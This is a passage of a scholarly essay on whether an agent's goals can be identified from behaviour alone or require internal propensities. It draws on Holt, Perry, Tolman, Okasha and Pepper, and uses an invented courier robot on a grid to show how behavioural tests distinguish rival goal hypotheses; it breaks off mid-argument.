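# Whether goals can be identified from behaviour alone or require persisting internal propensities

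## What it means to say that a system has a goal

A goal is the outcome a system acts to bring about. People constantly attribute goals to one another, and scientists attribute them to rats, salmon, torpedoes and computer programs, largely because someone who knows a system's goal can often predict its next move while knowing little else about it. Psychology, economics and biology rely on this practice, as does research on artificial intelligence, where engineers train systems whose inner workings they cannot easily interpret.

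Theorists have disagreed for more than a century about what it means to say that a system has a goal. Some hold that it means the system's behaviour has a certain observable relation to its surroundings. Others hold that a goal is a lasting condition inside the system that steers its behaviour. Current work on AI is divided in the same way. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) sort this work into behavioural approaches, which infer goals from what a model does, and mechanistic ones, which look for goals in its internal states.

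### End states and goals

A process does not have a goal merely because it stops somewhere. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Perry examined a series of physical processes to find out what they lack that goal-directed ones have. A body that slows down tends towards rest, but its earlier motion no more happens for the sake of rest than for the sake of the slow motion just before it. Rest seems special only to an observer. A river likewise runs to the sea, and the slope of the land "favours" this only in the sense that the slope is one of the causes.

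According to Perry, an act is done "for the sake of" a result when it happens because that result is in prospect, so that a different prospect would have led to a different act. He applied this strictly enough to exclude a thermostat. A thermostat keeps a house's temperature steady through all kinds of weather, but the furnace fires because the temperature has dropped, and Perry saw no sense in adding that it fires because firing will warm the house.

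A system can also have a goal that it never reaches. A salmon may head for its natal stream after the stream has dried up. Okasha (2022) uses this example in *Goal Attributions in Biology* against theories that tie goals too closely to outcomes.

Goals are easily confused with purposes and biological functions. A purpose, such as a knife's, comes from whoever made or uses the thing. A biological function is the benefit that led natural selection to preserve a trait. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink during the day. Their goal is to keep the light around them roughly constant, but the function of this movement is to gain another benefit that nearly always accompanies that light in nature. Wright took the benefit to be a steady supply of oxygen; Okasha thinks avoiding predators is more likely. An experimenter can establish the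 goal with artificial lamps, which separate the light from the benefit.

### The external and the internal position

On the external position, whether a system has a goal depends on how its behaviour relates to objects and outcomes outside it, and a definition need not mention what is inside the system. In 1915 the psychologist Holt, in *Response and Cognition II*, had already described an organism's behaviour as "a constant function" of some object. The best-known statement of the position is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, the founders of cybernetics, which is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. It proposed studying any object through its output and the relation of output to input, deliberately omitting its structure. It called behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition,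 in which the object reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its orderly movement is not directed to any particular final condition. The philosopher Ernest Nagel later named two outward marks of such systems: plasticity, meaning that the system can reach the goal from different starting points and by different paths, and persistence, meaning that it adjusts when something threatens to push it off course.

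On the internal position, a goal is a propensity, meaning a lasting condition that disposes the system to act in a certain way in the right circumstances. The psychologist Tolman, in *Instinct and Purpose*, explained the idea through an experiment in which Edward Thorndike shut a hungry kitten in a cage with food outside. The kitten squeezed, bit and clawed, apparently at random, until one movement happened to work the latch, and then it went out and ate. Tolman inferred that a "determining adjustment", which can also be called a governing propensity, lay beneath these varied movements. It makes the animal ready for this group of acts and not others, persists while they fail, and ends when one of them leads to the meal that removes the hunger. Perry's version emphasised that the animal learns to select the successful act, but Tolman thought the kitten's struggle was purposive even if it never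 learned anything.

Each position faces difficult cases. A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side and after any nudge, so it has both plasticity and persistence, but nobody thinks it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau examines several extra conditions meant to exclude the marble and finds that each either admits a slightly more complex device, such as a pendulum hanging from a balloon or one with a magnet beneath it, or excludes genuine cases. Internalists have to say which inner condition counts. The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but has no goal, and Okasha adds that the genome is too responsive to its surroundings to be a fixed set of instructions. Okasha prefers an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour, for instance because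 the system compares it with the current situation and acts to change that situation.

The disagreement is not about consciousness, and people who distrusted introspection could hold either position. At the outset, Tolman stated an interest in "how purpose works rather than in how it feels", and a representation in Okasha's sense need not be conscious. Perry also counted as a behaviourist. *The once and future behaviorism* (2014), a blog post on the history of psychology, reprints passages from a 1921 paper in which Perry answers the complaint that behaviourists leave consciousness out. Perry replies that the enlightened behaviourist gives up only "the introspective theory of consciousness", the theory that what people find by looking inward are the ultimate building blocks of the mind. An animal's reflex or habit seemed to Perry a more elementary mental fact than anything introspection could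 isolate.

### What a goal is, and how anyone could tell

Much of the argument has gone wrong by confusing what it is to have a goal (the constitutive question) with what could show that a system has one (the evidential question). These can have different answers. A physician diagnoses measles from a rash, for example, but measles is an infection and the rash is only a sign of it.

Nagel's main objection to Mayr was that nobody can observe the program that controls an animal's behaviour, yet people reliably judge whether the behaviour has a goal. He concluded that the judgement must rest on the behaviour, and that a definition should therefore be framed in behavioural terms. Okasha replies that this confuses how we can tell whether something is goal-directed with what makes it so. Watching the behaviour may well be the usual way to find out, but it does not follow that the goal consists in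 the behaviour.

Once the questions are apart, a theorist can answer them differently:

- *External on what a goal is, internal on the evidence.* A goal is nothing over and above a pattern in what the system does and would do, but the quickest way to learn that pattern may be to open the casing and read the program.
- *Internal on what a goal is, external on the evidence.* A goal is an inner state, but careful experiments on behaviour can reveal it, as when a psychologist spoils a rat's taste for a food and then watches whether the rat still presses the lever that delivers it.

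### A courier robot

An invented example makes the distinctions clearer. A courier robot works on a five-by-five grid of cells. It moves one cell at a time, north, south, east or west, and stays where it is if a wall or an obstacle blocks the move. In training, every run starts in the south-west corner, and the charger is always in the north-east corner. By the end of training, the robot reaches the charger without error, moving four cells east and then four north.

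Three terms describe how the robot came to do so. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on grids much like this one in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes. Here the engineers chose one point for reaching the charger and nothing for anything else. Training uses the reward function to shape the policy. The robot makes many runs, and after each one a program adjusts the policy so that moves that led to points become more likely. The points are part of the training program, and the finished robot need not contain any trace of the rule that produced them.

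The robot may be seeking the charger, or it may be seeking the north-east corner, where the charger has always been. It may also seek nothing and just replay a stored list of eight moves. A robot of any of these three kinds would have earned full reward in training. A reward function for reaching the corner, like many others, would have given the same rewards at the same moments, so no amount of further training on the same floor could favour the charger over the corner.

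Two changes to the floor help. The engineers can move the charger to the north-west corner, or return it to its original place and block the third cell from the south on the east side, which is on the usual route.

| What the robot does | Charger moved to the north-west | Usual route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks the charger | Goes north-west | Goes round and arrives |
| Seeks the corner | Goes north-east | Goes round and arrives |
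| Replays the route | Goes north-east | Stops at the obstacle |

Moving the charger distinguishes charger-seeking from the other two hypotheses but does not distinguish corner-seeking from following a stored route. Blocking the route distinguishes only the stored-route hypothesis from the others, so both tests are needed to separate all three.

Another test, starting the robot from a different cell to see whether it still arrives, is nearly useless because the robot will arrive on every hypothesis. Even if it is only following the stored route, four moves east will bring it to the east wall from anywhere on the floor, with any surplus moves wasted, and four moves north will then bring it to the corner. The stored route therefore has one half of Nagel's plasticity, arrival from any starting point, because the walls constrain the robot as the sides of the bowl constrain the marble. If the robot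 started in the middle of the south side, only an observer who logged each move, and not just the arrival, would notice it pushing twice against the east wall before turning north.

Even the useful tests can give ambiguous results. A robot that stops at the obstacle may be replaying a route, or it may be seeking the charger but unable to go round obstacles because it never met one in training. Arghal and colleagues identify this as a standing problem for behavioural measures, because consistent failure can reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. Moving the charger would help distinguish the two, since a robot that seeks the charger but cannot handle detours should still set off north-west across an open floor.

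"Seeks the charger" also covers several hypotheses. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a mouse on a grid that may be after some cheese. They ask whether it would run after a new piece that replaced the old one, and whether it would still go for the cheese if it could eat it only later. In the robot's case, the goal might be this particular charger, any charger, or a full battery. Moving the charger does not distinguish these goals, but swapping in a different charger or cutting the power to the old one would. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such difficulties that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well some formal model fits the system. The mouse example does not quite establish this, because many of their questions can be tested separately, although the list of such questions has no natural end.

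### Behaviour, dispositions and their causes

The tests work because they go beyond what the robot has done so far. The log records its actual behaviour, which is the same eight moves repeated. Its dispositions are what it would do in situations that may never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The robot can stand in any of 25 cells and the charger in any of the other 24, which makes 600 situations before anyone adds an obstacle. The trained robot's usual trip includes eight of them. Training covered at most 24, even if the robot's early fumbling took it across the whole floor, because the charger never moved. The three hypotheses imply the same behaviour in the eight situations on the usual trip but differ elsewhere.

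The same dispositions can have different internal causes. One robot might locate the charger with a camera and work out a path to it. Another might use a table of 600 entries, one for each situation, that lists the same moves. On an open floor the two would be disposed to behave identically, though their workings would have little in common.

A careful externalist will not identify a goal with actual behaviour, which, as Okasha says, leaves the goal heavily underdetermined. The stronger version of externalism appeals to dispositions, so it can distinguish the charger-seeker from the route-replayer by what each would do in other circumstances. Okasha grants that hypothetical behaviour may help, but thinks it better to drop the "behaviorist pretence" and appeal to internal factors directly. The two sides disagree about the robot with the table. It has the same goal as the robot with the camera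 if a goal consists in dispositions, but it may have no goal if a goal consists in a governing propensity or an inner representation.

In practice, a difference in mechanism often shows up in behaviour once somebody finds the right situation. Experiments that Okasha cites found that *Portia* spiders follow a simple rule when hunting, turning one way or another depending on whether they see horizontal lines. Their hunting looks like planning because they seem to survey the ground before setting off, then make long detours on which they lose sight of the prey.

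Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify a system's goal under strong assumptions: the situation is fully observable, the agent chooses the best possible actions for its goal, it carries that goal over perfectly into new environments, and the observer is free to design those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. The courier's engineers can rearrange the floor, but they have no guarantee that a robot trained with the charger in one corner will pursue the same goal when they move the charger.

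## Purpose as a constant relation between behaviour and an object

Edwin Holt, who taught Tolman psychology at Harvard, made an early and thorough case for the external position in *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), which includes his paper "Response and Cognition" as a supplement. He thought that a scientist discovers an animal's purpose much as a physicist discovers a law of motion, by finding out what the movement depends on. For Holt, the purpose is that dependence, so the scientist doesn't need to find anything further behind the movement.

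### Beads and functions

Holt began with physics. On what he called the "bead theory" of causation, a process is a string of states, each of which causes the next. A falling ball is in state *a*, then *b*, then *c*. But nothing in *b* shows why *c* must follow, so believers in the theory added a hidden push, the *vis viva* or "force", to get from one state to the next. Holt considered the push a myth. Physicists did better once they asked what the ball is doing. It is moving towards the centre of the earth, and would fall in the same way without the table and chair it passes or the floor it hits. Its fall depends on its own mass, the earth's mass and the distance between their centres. Holt called such a dependence a "constant function", a relation that stays the same while the things it relates change.

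Holt accused the psychologists of his day of still stringing beads. Some traced an act back through the nerves until they were describing a flow of ions and no longer the man they had set out to explain. Others put an unobservable "consciousness" behind the act, in the role *vis viva* had once had in physics. Holt asked why a boy goes fishing. The bead theorist cites the boy's previous state, and the believer in purposes of the traditional kind cites an idea of the goal in the boy's mind. Holt answered that the boy's behaviour has become organised enough to respond to such a thing as fish in a pond.

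### Holt's definition of behaviour

Holt defined behaviour as a process of release that is "a function of factors external to the mechanism released". He reached this definition in three steps:

1. Behaviour releases stored energy. An animal moves on energy from its food, and the stimulus only sets the movement off.
2. Behaviour is not a function of the immediate stimulus.
3. Behaviour is a function of some object, process or feature of the surroundings.

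Holt's claim about the immediate stimulus separates him from stimulus-response psychology, which explains an act by finding the stimulus that triggers it. He accepted that reflexes make up behaviour, and he called the bee a purely reflex creature. But he argued that reflexes working together achieve something that a list of stimuli and movements leaves out.

In the book's second chapter, Holt illustrates this with an imaginary water animal. It has an eyespot on each side of its front end, and a nerve connects each eyespot to a fin on the opposite side of its rear. Light on the right eyespot makes the left fin beat, which turns the animal to the right, like a rowboat with one oar. When it has turned far enough for light to reach the left eyespot as well, the right fin beats too and the animal swims straight towards the light. Either reflex alone would only make it spin. If the light moves,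 the animal follows it. Holt then adds a third reflex that stops the fins when the water gets too hot, and says that the animal now has two purposes.

When the animal swims towards a lamp, the stimulus is the light that has already entered its eyespots, not the lamp itself. As more reflexes combine, the momentary stimulus matters less to a description of what the animal is doing. Holt called this the "recession of the stimulus". He complained that the physiologist Albrecht Bethe, if asked what a bee was doing, would report that its eye was stimulated and it darted to a flower, and that its organ of smell was stimulated and it rubbed antennae with another bee. Holt thought anyone else could see that the bee was storing honey in its home. "Home" does not name a single physical thing, because when the swarm moves, the bee forgets the old hive and stores honey elsewhere.

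Holt overstated his claim that behaviour is not a function of the immediate stimulus. Anyone who knew the water animal's wiring could predict each stroke of its fins from the light on its two eyespots, so its behaviour is a function of the immediate stimulus. A complete stroke-by-stroke account would still leave out the fact that the strokes all lead to the lamp. Holt's claim holds for this animal only as a claim about which description is useful. It holds more strictly where an animal's response depends on earlier events, because the present stimulus is then not enough to predict the act.

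Holt's definition also depends more on the requirement of stored energy than he acknowledged. A river's course depends on the shape of the land around it, and the definition excludes the river only because gravity drives it, not fuel of its own. A furnace with a thermostat burns stored fuel according to room temperature, and a battery-powered robot can follow a lamp. Both machines meet the definition, although Holt believed that nothing inorganic did, so both have purposes if meeting it is enough for having a purpose.

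### The removal test

Holt tested a description of what something is doing by asking what could be removed without changing the behaviour. By this test, a river flows to the next lower level of ground rather than to the sea, because removing the sea would not change its course but removing the lower ground would. A flock of birds crossing a green field would fly on if the field were not there, so it is more accurate to say that the birds are flying south, though Holt thought that even this was only a rough approximation to the law of migration. A hen that clucks to her chicks at the sight of a hawk would stop if either the hawk or the chicks were gone, so her clucking depends on both.

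Holt's most difficult example is a man walking past Holt's window. The window does not guide the man's walk, any more than it guides the fall of a dead leaf past it. He may be going to the theatre. But he may be a journalist, in which case the society column he means to write guides his steps more than the theatre or the play does. Holt leaves the case there, remarking that "further investigation is needed".

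The object that the test finds need not be the goal. The hen's clucking depends on the hawk, but she is not trying to get the hawk. Holt therefore distinguished the object from what the behaviour does about it, and identified the will with what the behaviour does. On this view, a man who avoids draughts wills to avoid them.

Holt described all this as observation, but it also includes claims about what would happen in other circumstances. He imagines following another man who buys a railway ticket, travels to a city, hands over money in a real-estate office in return for a signed document and a bunch of keys, and comes home to direct the unloading of furniture. Holt says the man is buying a house and the ticket is incidental, because without railways he would have gone by stagecoach or on foot. Someone following him would not have seen what he would do without railways. To test such a claim,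 the circumstances have to change. Occasionally this happens naturally, as when the swarm leaves its hive, but usually someone has to intervene.

The courier robot shows why. Its log can't reveal how its moves depend on the charger's position, because that position never varied. If the engineers remove the charger and the robot still drives to the north-east, the charger was as incidental as the sea is to the river. That leaves the corner and the stored route. The engineers can't remove the corner, but they can move it by adding two columns of cells on the east side and two rows on the north. If they also put the charger in the new north-west corner, one run will distinguish all three hypotheses. A robot seeking the charger will drive north to it, one seeking the corner will go to the new north-east corner, and one replaying a stored route will stop after eight moves in the cell that used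 to be the corner.

By Holt's definition, the route-replayer has no purpose, even though it reached the charger on every run. He contrasted behaviour with a gunpowder explosion, which, once started by a match, depends only on the amount, quality and arrangement of the powder. Similarly, once the replayer starts, its movements depend only on its stored list of moves, except where walls block it.

### Choosing between correlated objects

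The removal test often counts too many things as the object of behaviour. A hawk cannot hunt by sight in total darkness, but daylight is not its goal. Holt sometimes wrote of displacing a thing instead of abolishing it, and displacement is the better test. The hawk changes course when the mouse moves, but it keeps chasing the mouse as the sun moves across the sky.

Displacing an object may not show whether an animal is responding to the object or only to the immediate stimulus. Suppose that an experimenter hides the lamp from Holt's water animal behind a screen and sets up a mirror so that the lamp's light arrives from the left. The animal will swim left, towards the mirror, though the lamp has not moved. Its behaviour depends on the direction of the incoming light, and it followed the lamp only because the light normally comes from the lamp's direction. A more capable animal might swim round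 the screen, and then Holt could say that it was responding to the lamp itself. So experimenters have to establish the recession of the stimulus for each animal, and Holt's own example does not show it.

Migration raises a similar problem. Perry says that the autumn temperature starts a bird on its way south, and that the whole flight protects it against the winter that follows. On this account, keeping the air warm in autumn would keep the bird at home, but if winter failed to arrive after the bird had left, that would not change its having left. The test therefore identifies the autumn chill, although the flight protects the bird from winter.

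### Objects that are not there

If the pond has no fish in it and the boy does not know this, he will sit there just as long, so by the removal test his behaviour does not depend on fish in the pond. There is no other obvious object outside him that it could depend on instead. The same difficulty arose again decades later, when cyberneticists defined purpose by reference to a target.

Holt has a good answer for objects in the past. A photograph of a motor race is still a record of the cars after the race is over, and describing it as mottled black and white paper would miss this. Similarly, when an animal responds to a past event, something in its nerves connects the event to the act. Holt borrowed the physiologist Charles Sherrington's phrase "so-to-say stored stimuli" for this connection, but he thought the event explained more than the nerves did. Holt could therefore say that the boy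 is responding to fish he caught last summer. That would explain why the boy is at the pond, but he wants fish he has not caught yet.

Holt says very little about how behaviour relates to future objects. He writes that the objects of behaviour may be "past, present, or future" and that inorganic mechanisms show similar forward relations, but he names no such mechanism there. The removal test does not work for future objects, because removing something tomorrow does not change what an animal did today. Perry, who adopted the phrase "bead theory", objected that a law linking earlier states to later ones does not mean that the earlier ones happen for the sake of the later ones.

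Holt had to resort to metaphysics to account for hallucinations. In 1915 he wrote that a person's body adjusts to hallucinated things as if they were there, and that "in some sense or other they are there", like objects in a mirror. He had already worked out this comparison in *The Place of Illusory Experience in a Realistic World* (1912). A mirror shows a room in the space occupied by the wall behind it, and nobody concludes that the reflected room exists only in a mind. Holt held that hallucinated objects likewise have being, whether or not they are real. He thought hallucinations arise when the nervous system generates, without outside stimulation, currents of the same frequencies that ordinary colours and sounds produce in it.

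The comparison between a hallucination and a reflection fails Holt's test. Removing the chair in front of a mirror also removes its reflection, but to remove a hallucinated snake, a doctor would have to change the currents in the patient's nerves. The patient's flight from the snake therefore depends on something inside the mechanism, so by Holt's definition it is not behaviour. Holt allowed that an internal organ may, in rare cases, be the object of a response, but that exception does not apply here because the patient is running from a snake rather than from his own nerves.

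Error raises a related problem. If an animal's purpose is whatever its behaviour in fact depends on, it is not clear how the animal could ever pursue the wrong thing. If the courier robot drives up to a bucket that looks like a charger, its behaviour turns out to depend on charger-like appearances, so by this definition it has found what it was looking for. Holt offered two accounts of error, but neither explains why the robot is mistaken. In 1912 he treated error as a contradiction between propositions, and argued that contradiction is no more mental than the conflict between two waves that would push one particle in opposite directions. In 1915 he explained wrong conduct as a response to too little of the environment. A child who plays with fire responds to its brightness and ignores the consequences, and learning corrects this by bringing more of the situation into the response. This is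 a plausible account of incomplete behaviour, but we can call the robot's trip a mistake only if we already have a reason to say that it was after chargers and not things that look like them.

### What Holt put inside the organism

Holt defined purpose, for which he borrowed Freud's word "wish", more broadly than behaviour. In the opening chapter, he described a wish as a course of action that "some mechanism of the body is set to carry out", whether or not it ever does. He called this readiness a motor set or motor attitude, and compared it to the music in a phonograph record. By this definition, a man who is prepared to lie in answer to a question has the purpose of lying even if nobody asks it.

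Holt can concede this and still hold the external position, by saying that the motor set is inside the body but that only its direction towards something outside determines which purpose it is. On this reading, his view concerns what an organism is disposed to do, and the motor set is the physical basis of that disposition. The encyclopedia entry *Holt, Edwin Bissell (1873–1946)* describes an "oscillation" in his writings between behaviourist and subjectivist ideas, and counts his talk of a "capacity to respond" as subjectivist. That seems unfair, since a capacity to respond is no more subjective than gunpowder's capacity to explode. But the capacity is internal, and Holt needed it to account for purposes that nobody acts on.

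Holt also let conditions inside the organism modify its responses. On his account, feelings complicate the relation between behaviour and its object as wind and friction complicate a fall. This comparison may suit a passing irritation, but it does not fit hunger, which Holt does not discuss at this point. A dog that has just eaten may ignore meat it would have crossed a field to reach an hour earlier. Friction slows a falling ball but does not stop it, whereas a full stomach can abolish the dog's response to the meat. Any constant function that covers both the hungry dog and the fed one has to include the dog's internal state.

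Holt's account of conflicting wishes depends even more heavily on internal states. He recalls a husband who spent two hours one evening asking his wife whether she was comfortable and whether she needed more wraps. Her protests made no difference, which by Holt's own method is evidence that the questions did not depend on her comfort. But they might have come from nerves or habit, and Holt says he knew "from other sources" that the motive was torture. He thought that suppressed wishes also shape dreams, jokes and slips, even while other wishes stop the person from acting on them. A suppressed wish can have these effects only if it is a lasting bodily state that acts on other states.

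## Purpose as a learned propensity that selects among trial acts

Ralph Barton Perry, Holt's colleague at Harvard, agreed with Holt that purpose is part of nature and that an investigator can study it from outside. But Perry gave a much larger role to the kind of lasting internal state that Holt had needed to explain suppressed wishes. In the theory Perry developed between 1917 and 1926, an animal acts with a purpose when an internal propensity stays active through a series of trial acts and selects the act whose expected result would satisfy it. He began by examining the processes that people mistake for purpose.

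### Why a tendency is not a purpose

Holt had explained a process by a law that covers all of it, rather than by each event pushing the next. Perry noticed that this could make every physical process look purposive. A law fixes the later states of a process as well as the earlier ones, so the present might seem to depend on the future as much as on the past.

He answered with the law for a body falling from rest, v = gt, where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time since it began to fall. After two seconds the body is falling at about 19.6 metres per second, whether it goes on to fall for another minute or hits a ledge at once. Its speed depends only on what has already happened. Someone who knows its speed at three seconds can work out its speed at two, but only by assuming that it has already been falling for three seconds.

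The second law of thermodynamics, by which energy spreads out until it can do no more work, does not show purpose either. Perry said that the law would be purposive only if each change of energy happened at least partly because it was a step towards that final condition. A remarkable outcome is not evidence of purpose. Perry quoted the philosopher George Herbert Palmer on the storm that struck the Spanish Armada. Separate chains of causes produced the storm and the sailing, and nobody could have foreseen the wreck by studying only one of them. The wreck mattered greatly to England, but that is not evidence that anything brought the storm and the fleet together on purpose.

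### Three kinds of adjustment

Living things drift towards an end state, but they also counteract disturbances, which Perry called "complementary adjustment". Changes in the surroundings, which occur independently of the organism, release energy it holds in reserve, and its response combines with the disturbance to give a constant or orderly result. A candle flame doesn't do this, because it recovers its shape after a gust only because the gust has stopped.

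In *compensatory* adjustment, the response cancels the disturbance:

O₁ + E − R = O₁

Here O₁ is the organism's normal state, E is the effect of the environment and R is the effect of the response. A disturbance of 3 leads to a response of 3, and a disturbance of 5 to a response of 5. Coughing, for instance, clears a particle from the larynx.

*Progressive* adjustment takes the organism to a state it has never been in before, as in growth. Each response combines with the environment to produce the next state in a series: O₁ + E₁ + R₁ = O₂, then O₂ + E₂ + R₂ = O₃, and so on. Perry illustrated this with a series of sums:

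| Environment | Response | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | +3 | 5 |

The sums of environment and response follow an orderly series, although neither does so alone. The series continues up to 10, when the organism is mature and compensatory adjustment takes over.

In *preparatory* adjustment, the organism responds before the disturbance arrives, so its responses balance the changes only over the whole series. Perry's example is the migrating bird. Suppose the bird loses 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of warmth to the growing cold in four successive weeks, and gains 4, 3, 2 and 1 from its flight. The gain doesn't equal the loss in any week, but both add up to 10. Because the larger gains come first, the bird avoids the disturbance and never has a deficit to repair.

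### What the thermostat lacks

Perry summarised all three kinds of adjustment in one formula, E + R = C, where C is the constant or orderly result. A thermostat set to 20°C satisfies it. The furnace adds 8 degrees if the house would otherwise be at 12°C, and 3 degrees if it would be at 17°C. The governor of a steam engine also satisfies it, by letting in less steam when the engine runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. Perry accepted both as genuine adjustment even though people had designed them, because he thought such mechanisms might have arisen naturally.

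But anyone who knows E and C can calculate R, and the result has no separate influence on what the device does. Perry argued that an act happens *because of* its result only if the result is itself an independent variable, so that the act would not occur if the result were different. Suppose a workman connects the ducts wrongly and the hot air escapes outdoors. The furnace no longer warms the room, but the thermostat keeps it burning because the room is still at 12°C.

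A thermostat responds to results in a weaker sense, since it switches the furnace off once the room is warm. Cyberneticists revived the argument that it has a purpose in 1943 and 1950. On Perry's account, the warm room is just a new stimulus. The rule that connects temperature to firing the furnace stays the same whatever the result.

Perry judged instinct in the same way. Natural selection may explain why squirrels store food in autumn, because their ancestors survived when their responses suited the coming winter. That would explain why a squirrel has this rule of response, but it doesn't show that the squirrel stores food because of what storing will achieve.

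Perry conceded that it would not be nonsense to call the thermostat's set temperature "good", and wrote that the important thing was "to distinguish principles, and not to label them". He preferred to keep the language of purpose for adjustment that is "plastic or modifiable", so his exclusion of the thermostat is partly a decision about how to use the word "purpose". But he also made a factual claim, that the thermostat's responses do not depend on what they achieve, and the misconnected ducts show that this is correct.

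### How the propensity selects an act

The result of an act comes after the act and cannot influence it, so Perry's demand seems impossible to meet unless something already present stands in for the result. Perry's 1917 paper ended by referring readers to a sequel, "Docility and Purposiveness" (1918). An animal is docile, or teachable, if its behaviour changes according to whether its earlier acts led to the goal. The results of earlier acts can therefore influence a later act of the same kind.

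Expectation connects those past results to the future. In 1917 Perry had provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. In *General Theory of Value* (1926) he combined expectation with the governing propensity. A propensity such as hunger is incomplete until the animal eats. Experience has taught the animal what to expect from various acts, and it performs one of them because the expected result agrees with what the propensity still lacks. Perry gave a shorter version in his Gifford lectures on value, published in 1954. The opening chapter, *The Definition of Value in Terms of Interest*, defines an interest as "a train of events determined by expectation of its outcome".

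An extended version of Thorndike's experiment with the kitten shows how the parts fit together:

1. An experimenter shuts a hungry kitten in a cage with fish outside. Hunger makes the kitten restless and ready to eat.
2. The kitten tries to squeeze between the bars. This gets it no food, so it stops squeezing, but it is still hungry.
3. It bites a bar, with the same result.
4. It claws at whatever it can reach and catches a loop of string. The door opens, and the kitten goes out and eats. Its hunger ends, and so does the struggle.
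5. The next day, the experimenter puts the kitten back, just as hungry and with the same fish outside. It squeezes once and then claws the loop. A few days later it claws the loop at once.
6. The experimenter ties the door shut. The kitten claws the loop several times, gives up and goes back to squeezing and biting.
7. The experimenter unties the door and lets the kitten relearn the trick, then feeds it before shutting it in. The kitten ignores the loop and goes to sleep.

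The kitten faces the same situation in steps 1 and 5 but behaves differently, so no fixed rule determines its response from the present situation. A thermostat would do the same thing on both days. In step 6 the result of clawing changes and the kitten soon stops clawing, unlike the thermostat with the misconnected ducts, which did not stop. Step 7 shows that the kitten must be hungry, as well as see the loop, to produce the learned act.

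On Perry's theory, the first day is a doubtful case. *The Nature of Intelligence* (1924), by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, describes the lowest form of trial and error as random behaviour that an animal keeps up until it is satisfied. Perry did not think this amounted to purpose. In another of the Gifford lectures, *The Object of Interest*, he considered an animal that is short of food and moves about at random until it happens to get some. The lack of food causes the movements and the food stops them, but this is only cause and effect. The food becomes a goal when the prospect of it guides the movements. In a further lecture, *Modes of Interest*, he used the term "sub-interest" for a state that has everything an interest needs except this kind of cognition.

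Tolman considered the kitten's first struggle purposive even if it never learned anything. Whether Perry would agree depends on what the kitten expects on the first day. If it can smell the fish and squeezes through the bars on that side, it already seems to expect food there, and Perry could agree. If it thrashes equally on all sides, Perry would say that it has only a sub-interest. Tolman could reply that hunger still keeps the struggle going and ends it at the right moment, and this is true in both cases.

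Expectation also helps with two problems that Holt left unsolved. The boy at the empty pond expects to catch fish, and *Modes of Interest* allows a real interest to have an object that doesn't exist. The courier robot that drives up to a bucket has made a mistake if it expected to receive current there, although Perry must then explain what makes this an expectation of current.

### The argument in steps

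Perry's writings don't set out the argument as a list, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. An act has a purpose only if it happens because of the result in prospect.
2. In a mere tendency or an automatic adjustment, present conditions and a fixed rule determine what happens, whatever the act is going to achieve.
3. So tendencies and automatic adjustments are not purposive.
4. A future result cannot influence a present act. Only something that already exists, such as an expectation formed by earlier results, can do so on its behalf.
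5. An expectation is not enough to produce an act, because an animal may be indifferent to what it expects. It must also have a propensity that favours one outcome over others.
6. This propensity must outlast the acts that fail, or the animal would stop trying after the first failure.
7. So a purposive act requires a lasting internal propensity, which selects the act because its expected result agrees with what the propensity still lacks.

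*The Object of Interest* illustrates the fifth step with a rumour. Two people may believe the rumour equally firmly, though one hopes it is true and the other dreads it. A third may simply wait to see. Their expectation is the same, so it cannot explain why one tries to bring the event about and another tries to prevent it.

The fourth step is easier to dispute. An externalist can agree that something inside the animal must carry the effects of the past but deny that it has to be an expectation. A change in the kitten's nerves might make clawing more likely without representing food. Step 6 of the kitten's story gives Perry some support, because the kitten gives up clawing when no food follows. But each unrewarded attempt might weaken the clawing without any expectation. To show that the kitten has an expectation, the experimenter would have to change what it knows about the outcome without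 letting it practise the act.

### Pepper's selective systems

The philosopher Stephen Pepper developed the theory further in *The Sources of Value* (1958). His central concept was the "selective system", in which a single source of energy, such as a drive, both produces trial acts and activates a standard that keeps some of them and rejects others. A thirsty hiker, for example, looks behind a rock, tries a dry stream bed and then finds a spring. Thirst drives the search and also determines that the spring counts as success and the dry stream bed as failure.

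In a later article in *Zygon*, Pepper emphasised that these standards belong to the structure of the process. Anyone who describes the process will find that it already sorts acts into correct and incorrect ones. This answers a worry behind Perry's discussion of tendencies. A moving body's state of rest is special only because an observer takes an interest in it, but the hiker's thirst makes the dry stream bed a failure regardless of who is watching.

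Perry did not accept that a drive alone could supply the goal. Tolman and Pepper described drives as ending in "quiescence", the calm that follows when an animal gets what it needed. *The Object of Interest* argues that quiescence comes too late to be a goal. A house, for example, is the builder's goal only until it is built. Perry also denied that the goal could be the satisfaction of the interest. Hunger is an interest in food. If it were an interest in satisfying hunger, we would have to ask what that hunger was an interest in, and so on without end. For Perry, the object of an interest has to guide the activity from start to finish.

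This argument defeats the view that the goal is simply the state in which activity stops. It is less effective against Pepper, because the hiker's thirst is already for water and not sand during the search. Pepper's drive has no direction at the outset, so direction has to come from the hiker's expectations about where water collects. Pepper included these expectations in his theory as "anticipatory sets", which an agent develops through conditioning.

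Pepper's requirement of a single source also complicates the case of the courier robot, because the standard of success during training was in the program that adjusted the robot's policy. The robot and the program were docile together, but if the engineers switch the program off, the finished robot no longer learns from results. By Perry's and Pepper's criterion, the robot has a purpose of its own only if training has left something inside it that persists through failed moves and selects among new ones.

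### Docility as an external relation

An externalist can accept everything the kitten did and deny that it supports the internal position. Holt's function related behaviour to objects in the surroundings. We can extend it to include the past:

R = f(E, H)
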